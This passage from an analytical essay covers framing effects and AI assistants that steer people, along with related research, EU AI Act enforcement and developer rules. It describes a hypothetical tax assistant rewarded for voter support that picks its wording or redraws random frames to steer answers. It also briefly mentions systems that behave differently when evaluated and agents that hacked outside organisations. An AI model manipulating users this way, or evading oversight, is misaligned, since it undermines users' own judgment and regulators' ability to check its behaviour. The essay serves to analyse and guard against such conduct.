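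Here *X* is the set of options, *d* is the frame, and *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options she is willing to choose from *X* under that frame. *G* is the set of situations the economist accepts as guidance.

Suppose there are three possible tax laws. Under *x*, the gap between childless people and parents is larger for the rich. Under *y*, it is the same for everyone, and under *z*, parents pay more than the childless. The voter ranks them *x*, *y*, *z* in the surcharge frame and *y*, *x*, *z* in the reduction frame, so she makes these choices:

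| Laws on offer | Surcharge frame | Reduction frame |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* and *z* | *x* | *y* |
| *x* and *y* | *x* | *y* |
| *x* and *z* | *x* | *x* |
| *y* and *z* | *y* | *y* |

She never chooses *z* when *x* or *y* is available, so the rule ranks both above *z*. It doesn't rank *x* against *y*, because she chooses *x* over *y* in one frame and *y* over *x* in another. An assistant acting for her must therefore not adopt *z*, and it cannot claim that her choices favour either *x* or *y* over the other. Whoever chooses the frame can still determine which of the two she chooses.

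The last two rows show that an assistant can also steer her by leaving an option off the list. If it omits *y*, she chooses *x* in either frame, and if it omits *x*, she chooses *y*. So the rule limits an assistant only if someone else ensures the list is complete.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation is never circular. If *x* beat *y*, *y* beat *z* and *z* beat *x*, the voter could not choose anything from the full list, but she has to choose something. They also show that no law on a list can unambiguously beat one she picks from it. When her choices within each frame follow a consistent ranking, as they do here, the relation amounts to unanimity across frames. Unlike the unanimity rule of Carroll and colleagues, it gives no advantage to the existing law.

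Adding a frame can only remove rankings. Suppose the assistant finds a third description, which presents the tax as a charge for using schools, and the voter then puts *z* first. Now she sometimes chooses *z* with the other two available, so all three laws are unranked. Anyone free to add frames could undo most of what the rule achieves. Bernheim and Rangel let the economist drop situations that confuse or manipulate people, but the economist must already know which frames manipulate.

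Letting the voter choose her own frame would not solve the problem either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choice situations is just another choice situation, and the assistant would still have to word the question of which frame she wants.

### People who answer the same way in every frame

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that unambiguous choice gives no information about the people whom the frame affects. It is also hard to apply, because researchers usually see each person choose in only one frame. Their own method analyzes groups rather than individuals.

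They imagine a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. If they have to opt out, 65% do. If the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and no one rejects an option because it is the default, then the 40% who opted in would have given permission under either policy, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. Both groups chose against the default. The remaining 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 53% want to give permission.

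If the order pushed nobody the opposite way in the survey about journalists, the earlier split with the fewest changeable people applies: 36% would always say yes, 27% would always say no, and 37% would answer according to the order. A pollster could publish all three numbers to show readers how much of the result depended on whoever ordered the questions. Under that assumption, 57% of the consistent respondents say yes, but without it the share could be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

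Goldin and Reck also estimate what the inconsistent people prefer, for example by looking at consistent people with similar characteristics. This requires care because the two groups can differ in more than their consistency. In pension data that Goldin and Reck studied, employees' sensitivity to the default was related to whether they wanted to enrol.

Most people plausibly have a preference about pensions for the method to estimate. But if some of the 37% have no determinate view about communist journalists, the method would assign them the view of people who resemble them. That might be a sensible way to make a decision, but it would be inaccurate to report the assigned view as what those people think.

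### Acting without knowing which frame counts

A government can't leave two laws unranked forever, because it has to either keep the current one or pass the other. In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) ask what a well-meaning planner should do when people's choices depend on the frame and the planner doesn't know which frame reveals what they should choose. They treat the frames rather like different people whose interests conflict.

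One option is to give each frame *f* a weight *w*<sub>f</sub>, which stands for the probability that it is the right one, and to choose the law with the highest weighted score:

*W*(*x*) = Σ<sub>f</sub> *w*<sub>f</sub> *u*<sub>f</sub>(*x*),

where *u*<sub>f</sub>(*x*) is the person's score for *x* in frame *f*. A planner who can't settle on one set of weights can instead consider all the plausible ones and choose the law whose worst result is best. If any weights at all are plausible, this means judging each law by its lowest score.

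Here are the voter's earlier scores, with an invented compromise added:

| | Surcharge frame | Reduction frame | Equal weights | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gap for the rich | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Same gap for everyone | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses the larger gap. If the planner instead compares the options by their lowest scores, the planner chooses the compromise, which nobody ranks first in either frame but which scores at least 5 in both. Naik and Reck show more generally that, other things being equal, a cautious planner prefers policies whose evaluation depends less on the frame.

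This depends on comparing scores between frames. If the voter scores everything three points higher when she thinks about reductions, the lowest scores become 7, 3 and 5, and the cautious planner switches to the larger gap, although the voter's ranking within each frame hasn't changed. The order under equal weights stays the same after this change, but some ways of stretching one frame's scale would alter it. Naik and Reck compare the difficulty to that of weighing one person's welfare against another's, and don't claim to have solved it.

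They also assume that some frame is right, even if nobody can find out which. They acknowledge that psychologists who think people construct their preferences might reject this, and reply that the assumption at least makes disagreements explicit. But when a preference is frame-indeterminate, no frame is right about what the person prefers, so the weights can't be probabilities. They would be a decision about how much each frame counts, which someone could still make openly and in advance.

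### What happens when people meet more than one frame

These rules combine answers that people give in separate frames. Perhaps the answers would converge if people met both frames before deciding.

Having people answer under both framings doesn't seem to be enough. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same people different frames, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. The people in McCaffery and Baron's tax study also judged both versions, and many still contradicted themselves. Someone can answer two equivalent questions without noticing that they are equivalent.

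Hearing the opposing frame as a challenge may help more. In a 2004 experiment that included problems like the disease problem, the political scientist James Druckman found that hearing the other frame, or discussing the problem with people who had started with that frame, often weakened framing effects and sometimes removed them.

Later work on politics is less encouraging. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied what adults and students thought about managing urban growth and about letting an extremist group hold a rally. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. The effects on attitudes were medium overall but small in studies where frames competed.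 Political frames often emphasise different considerations, so these findings may not carry over to frames that describe the same facts in different words, such as "surcharge" and "reduction".

The effect usually shrinks when frames compete, but people may still disagree. Suppose 70% of voters support a law in one frame, 30% in the other, and 50% after hearing both, whichever they heard first. The framing effect is gone, but the voters are as divided as they could be. Some may also still feel drawn both ways, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did.

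If strong frames beat weak ones, an assistant could also show people both sides and still steer them. To satisfy a rule that only required two frames, it might describe a poor childless couple struggling to pay the surcharge, then mention the tax break for rich parents in a dull sentence about brackets.

Putting options side by side also changes how people judge them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) report six studies with a total of 719 participants. Participants rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they judged each act separately. The ranking reversed when they judged the acts together, even when the same people judged them both ways. Bartels (2008) found something similar with policies that harm a resource to prevent greater harm. People who judged a policy alone were influenced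 by their moral rules, whereas people who compared policies side by side were influenced by the total harm and not by whether it was done or allowed.

These studies compared different acts, not two descriptions of one act, so they don't show that seeing equivalent frames side by side would mislead anyone. They do suggest that it would lead people to give more weight to whatever is easy to compare, such as a number. A side-by-side display may still be preferable because it lets people see more of the facts, but it also frames the choice.

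### Taking the choice of frame away from the assistant

Other procedures are meant to stop the assistant from choosing a frame because of the answer that frame will produce, rather than to discover the voter's real verdict.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the wording for everyone before anyone answers. The assistant can then no longer say "surcharge" to one voter and "reduction" to another based on what it predicts about each. But whoever fixes the wording can still choose it for its effect on the overall result, which in the journalist survey was 36% with one version and 73% with the other. Publishing the wording in advance would at least give opponents a chance to object.

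A random draw also removes that opportunity. If a coin toss had determined which question each respondent heard first, about 55% would have agreed to admit communist journalists. This figure depends on the odds and isn't the public's true opinion. If three-quarters of respondents had heard the American question first, it would have been about 64%. But the odds are easy to state and defend, and they don't depend on anyone's predicted answer. The draw also provides the data that Goldin and Reck's method needs.

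The assistant must not be able to draw again. If it can restart the conversation and toss a fair coin each time, it has an 87.5% chance of getting "surcharge" at least once in three tosses. A record of every draw would expose this, but a record of only the final conversations would not.

A person asking for advice may feel poorly served by a random frame, because luck decides her verdict. Disclosure suits her better. The assistant can use whichever word is clearer and show her how the same law could be described the other way. The assistant still controls the frame, so disclosure limits steering only if she uses the information, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that knowing about other descriptions may not be enough. Disclosure is probably more useful to journalists or auditors, who can compare the disclosed wordings across thousands of conversations.

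### Asking people how they may be influenced

Fixed or random frames treat everyone alike, but people may want different kinds of influence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can't distinguish welcome changes in preference from manipulative ones by tracing their causes. It has to learn what people think about their own preferences and how those preferences change. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a system that changed his taste would help him.

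They suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences should ask for consent before making it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents. They note that the comparison is imperfect, because the warning doesn't cover how the film will affect a particular viewer. They also suggest that a system show people the preferences it has inferred, so that they can correct any mistakes.

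The voter may have a firm view about being steered even if she has none about the gap. Ashton and Franklin think such higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but they concede that a system might set out to change them and then proceed with the person's approval.

A request for consent also has a frame, so a system may be able to influence the answer through its wording. An assistant could ask "May I point out things you might have missed?" or "May I try to change your mind?" about the same service. Goldin and Reck's example is closely related. Permission to use data for targeted advertising is permission to be influenced, and research has found that whether people give it depends on the default.

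Asking for consent to the request for consent would repeat the problem. A developer could borrow from Bernheim and Rangel and treat a person's consent as valid only if she would give it under both wordings and both defaults. If her answers differed, the assistant would not steer her. This rule favours people who would rather be left alone, and some who would have welcomed help will miss out on it. That bias seems reasonable if the alternative is an assistant that can get consent by choosing how to word the request.

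### Leaving the choice to the person

The assistant could also decline to give a verdict. It would state what each household pays, reject any law that loses in every frame, and let the voter choose among the rest. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a similar approach in medicine, where a project simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. The researchers discarded rules that did worse than another on some measure and no better on any, then let policymakers choose from those that remained.

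Abstaining removes the assistant's recommendation but not the frame, since she may have already used the word "surcharge" in her question. Some systems also can't abstain. A self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment and can't ask its passengers each time.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes a more active way to hand choices back. She thinks that two options can be *on a par*, or comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. A choice between two careers may be like this. She argues that nothing about how the options compare in such *hard choices* could make it permissible to toss a coin, whereas tossing one is permissible in cases of uncertainty or vagueness.

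A system should therefore recognise hard choices and refer them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's project to build simplified models of such a system. If a hiring system finds two candidates on a par, it alerts the hiring committee, which clarifies what matters most to it. The committee's answer then shapes how the system works. Chang's team is also developing an app that helps people work through the values at stake in a personal choice and prompts them to make a commitment that could resolve it.

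Chang holds that people can make an option better for themselves by committing to it, or can drift into it without committing. She also argues, as Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, that a machine can't replace a commitment by predicting it. This helps answer the tax assistant, which might say it merely supplied the verdict the voter was going to reach. If that verdict depends on a commitment the voter hasn't made, she didn't yet have a verdict for the assistant to supply.

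But Chang's claim is about how the options compare in value, while frame-indeterminacy is about what a person prefers. One person might be torn between two careers however the choice is framed, and another might reverse their verdict between frames even though the question has a right answer. The voter has a clear answer in each frame, so a system would have to ask her in both before it found any reason to flag her choice as hard.

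*AI Agents and Hard Choices* raises further doubts by arguing that a list of undominated options can't show which choices are hard. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated, since each does better on some measure, yet nobody finds that choice difficult. The paper also argues that human involvement is insufficient in many settings, and that picking arbitrarily is entirely appropriate when little is at stake, as between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. On that view, choosing a frame at random would be acceptable for a trivial question but less so for a tax that affects every family.

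The voter's commitment can also depend on the frame. If the app asks her what matters most, she may commit to helping the poor, which is what led her to opposite answers in the first place. She would have to commit to something more specific, such as easing the burden on the childless poor even if rich parents gain, and the app would have to present both sides of that trade-off to her. It could still word them badly, but if its developers reward it equally for either commitment, it gains nothing by wording them to favour one.

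## Do existing laws and company rules cover this?

A developer who gains from steering people has little reason to adopt these safeguards voluntarily. The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025, and the largest developers publish rules about how their models may influence people. Some of these rules depend on what the voter would otherwise have answered, and others on how the assistant chose its words.

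### The elements of the EU ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause the person to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

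The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret each element. They are not binding, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. They recommend reading the bans narrowly, since violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The tax assistant's technique probably counts as manipulative. The Commission thinks manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or other weaknesses. It also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest, and the word "surcharge" arguably makes people overlook the tax break for rich parents. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission notes in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they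 earn good ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Accuracy is no defence either, as the Court of Justice has held in consumer law that accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

The requirement that the decision be impaired also fits this case fairly well. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on the person's behaviour. The voter doesn't know that the same law could be described as a reduction, or that the assistant picked its wording to win her support. A regulator can say that knowing both would make her better informed, without saying how she should then answer. The regulator would still have to show that the impairment was substantial, which is harder if the voter has seen the exact bills.

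### "Otherwise" compared with what?

The ban becomes much less definite when it refers to the decision she would otherwise have taken. The assistant said "surcharge" and she supported the larger gap for the rich. Whether she would otherwise have done so depends on what replaces the assistant's question:

| What happens instead | Her answer | Did the assistant cause a decision she would not otherwise have taken? |
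|---|---|---|
| The assistant says "reduction" | Opposes the larger gap | Yes |
| A government leaflet says "surcharge" | Supports it | No |
| Nobody asks her | None | Yes, but the same is true of any question |
| She sees both descriptions | Perhaps no stable answer | Unclear |

By the first row's comparison, an assistant that said "reduction" would meet this element of the ban too.

A court could imagine the same conversation without the manipulative technique. Here, the technique is choosing a word for the answer it will produce, so the court would imagine an assistant that chose its words in some other way. If that assistant used the clearest word, and that was "surcharge", the voter's answer would have been the same. If it chose by tossing a coin, there would have been an even chance of a different answer. That might be enough, because the Commission thinks an effect need only be likely,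 or within the system's capability. But the court would have to decide which alternative to imagine, and the voter's preferences could not settle that choice.

The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from persuasion on the ground that manipulation usually leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. Comparing the voter's actual decision with the one she would make if fully aware helps if she has a latent preference that awareness would bring out. But if her preference is frame-indeterminate, she could know exactly what the assistant was doing and still feel drawn to both answers.

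Considering the effect on an average person, as EU consumer law does, doesn't help much either. If an assistant moves some voters towards the larger gap and others away from it, the average voter may appear unaffected. The Commission allows regulators to look at specific individuals when manipulation is personalised, but they would then need to know what each person would otherwise have decided.

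### Who suffers significant harm?

Harm is easier to define, because a regulator can compare household bills under the old and new laws. In the earlier example, childless households pay $1,000 more than parents with the same income. Suppose a new law changes that gap to $500 for the poor and $2,500 for the rich. If parliament leaves parents' bills alone, poor childless households save $500 and rich childless households pay $1,500 more. If it leaves childless households' bills alone, poor parents pay $500 more and rich parents save $1,500. The gaps are the same in both cases, but rich childless households lose money in the first and poor parents lose money in the second, whatever word the assistant used.

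Even so, the case against the assistant probably fails on this point. Every tax law costs somebody money, so a regulator who treated that cost as the harm would be taking sides on the tax. The voter is content, and her one answer has little effect on whether the law passes. Misleading the government about public opinion might harm democracy, but the Commission treats broader social harms mainly as factors that can aggravate physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. It also accepts that the ban doesn't cover manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

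The ban fits a medical case better. If a clinic's AI assistant framed an unnecessary operation to get patients to agree to it, the operation could injure them. That harm would be clear even if some patients had no determinate preference about surgery.

Other EU laws also leave gaps. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it protects consumers, and the voter isn't buying anything. The Digital Services Act bans "dark patterns", online interfaces that mislead or coerce people. The Commission says the aim is to prevent actions that may not match users' "genuine intentions". That aim fits someone who clicks "subscribe" by mistake, but the voter had no intention about the tax gap for the assistant to override.

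### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

National market surveillance authorities enforce the manipulation ban. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. But a government runs the tax assistant, and each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained further powers to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first major test, described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic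 over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and does not concern framing.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes don't help the voter. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and rolled back nothing already in force. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

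### Would protecting preferences help?

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that it should cover the manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour. A ban limited to behaviour might miss a system that changes what someone wants now but has no visible effect until much later. They proposed prohibiting systems that purposefully and materially "manipulate or distort" people's preferences.

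The final text still refers to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines mention effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. Mentioning preferences explicitly would help if the voter gave no public answer but came to favour the larger gap and voted accordingly a year later. But a regulator would still need an undistorted preference to compare with hers.

Franklin and colleagues' proposed test for "purposefully manipulative" techniques is more useful here. It combines incentives, intent and covertness, three of the axes used by Carroll and colleagues. Under the test, a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits from it. The tax assistant meets all four conditions because it could have said "reduction", registers the voter's answer, predicts the effect of each word and earns a reward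 for her support. None of these conditions depends on what she really wants. Like Klenk, they warn against relying too heavily on covertness.

### What the developers' rules forbid

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and conduct it wants from them, published in January 2026. It has separate rules against deception and manipulation. Claude must never try to create a false impression, even through true statements, "deceptive framing" or "selective emphasis". It also must not influence people in ways that bypass their rational agency, or use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological biases.

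These rules forbid certain aims and techniques, whatever answer the person gives. But the rule against selective emphasis covers only attempts to create a false impression, and a voter who understands every bill may have no false belief about the law. Choosing what to emphasise can even be kind, as in Anthropic's example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to the owner at the time.

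The rule against exploiting biases applies more directly, if a framing effect counts as a bias. Anthropic also offers a rough test for manipulation. It is a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. This test relies on a counterfactual about how the voter would react to the assistant's method, not about what she thinks of the tax gap.

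On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus, and to use neutral terms "where possible". For the tax, "gap" is less loaded than "surcharge". But the voter still has to picture a larger gap as either a heavier burden on the childless or a bigger break for parents, and so may fall back on one of the original frames. Anthropic admits that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions. Where it can't be neutral, it aims for value judgments that a wide range of people could reasonably accept.

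Companies that build products on Claude can change some of its political defaults but not its basic honesty rules. The constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions does not include manipulation, so Claude has to use judgment in applying the rules against manipulation.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an early 2025 version, says the company's models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". That rule concerns aims, but the Spec also covers techniques. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports a ban on steering people by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. In a discussion of taxation, for example, the model should give arguments on both sides. Developers may customise a model's style and subject matter but may not present it as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda, which is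 almost exactly what the tax assistant's operators did.

Some of these rules are firmer than others. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the instruction to take an objective point of view was only "user-level", so users and developers could override it. That version of the spec also forbade helping with targeted manipulation of political views. This ban seems to apply more clearly to an assistant that picks a frame for each voter than to one that says "surcharge" to everyone.

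Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025, one threshold has covered models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where this would reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. A model that reaches the threshold triggers a safety review before release. The framework has no rule about balance on contested questions, and a single misleading tax consultation would probably fall far below the threshold.

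| Rule | What it targets | Does it depend on what people would otherwise have thought or chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A technique, its effect on a decision, and harm | Yes |
| Franklin and colleagues' proposal | Distorted preferences, and how the system pursues an outcome | Yes for distortion, no for the test of purpose |
| Anthropic's constitution | Aims and techniques | No, although one test predicts how people would react to the method |
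| OpenAI's Model Spec | Hidden agendas and selective emphasis | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A capability that could lead to severe harm | Yes, but for groups of people |

The company rules seem to suit the tax case better than the law does, but they give much weaker protection because each company writes and enforces its own rules and can change them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and promises to report such failures openly.

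### What a regulator could prove

A regulator could measure some of the relevant facts. Suppose it randomly assigns 2,000 volunteers to read one of the two descriptions, and 70% of those who read "surcharge" support the larger gap, compared with 50% of those who read "reduction". The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. The regulator could conclude that at least roughly a fifth of people would answer differently in the other frame, but it couldn't identify them.

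Rewarding the assistant for the opposite answer would show why it says "surcharge". If its use of the word then fell from 88% of conversations to 12%, for example, it would be choosing the word because of the answer the word produces. This test requires the developer's cooperation or legal powers to obtain access. It may also require retraining the assistant, unless its goal is written in its instructions.

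Investigators could check training records for what the developer rewarded, and conversation logs for whether the wording varied with voters' age, income or politics. A language model may not store a prediction of each person's answer, so they would have to infer the targeting from such patterns. The wording might also vary for an innocent reason, that different groups find different words clearer. The regulator could check this by asking people from each group to explain the law back.

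To test whether voters made an informed decision, the regulator could check that they can work out the bills and know that both descriptions fit the same law. It could then tell them how the assistant chose its wording and ask whether they object, preferably phrasing the question in more than one way.

A clean test result isn't conclusive. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that detects an evaluation, stops its undesirable behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Records of ordinary conversations would therefore be stronger evidence than a staged test, but the developer or operator usually holds them, and they contain people's private political opinions.
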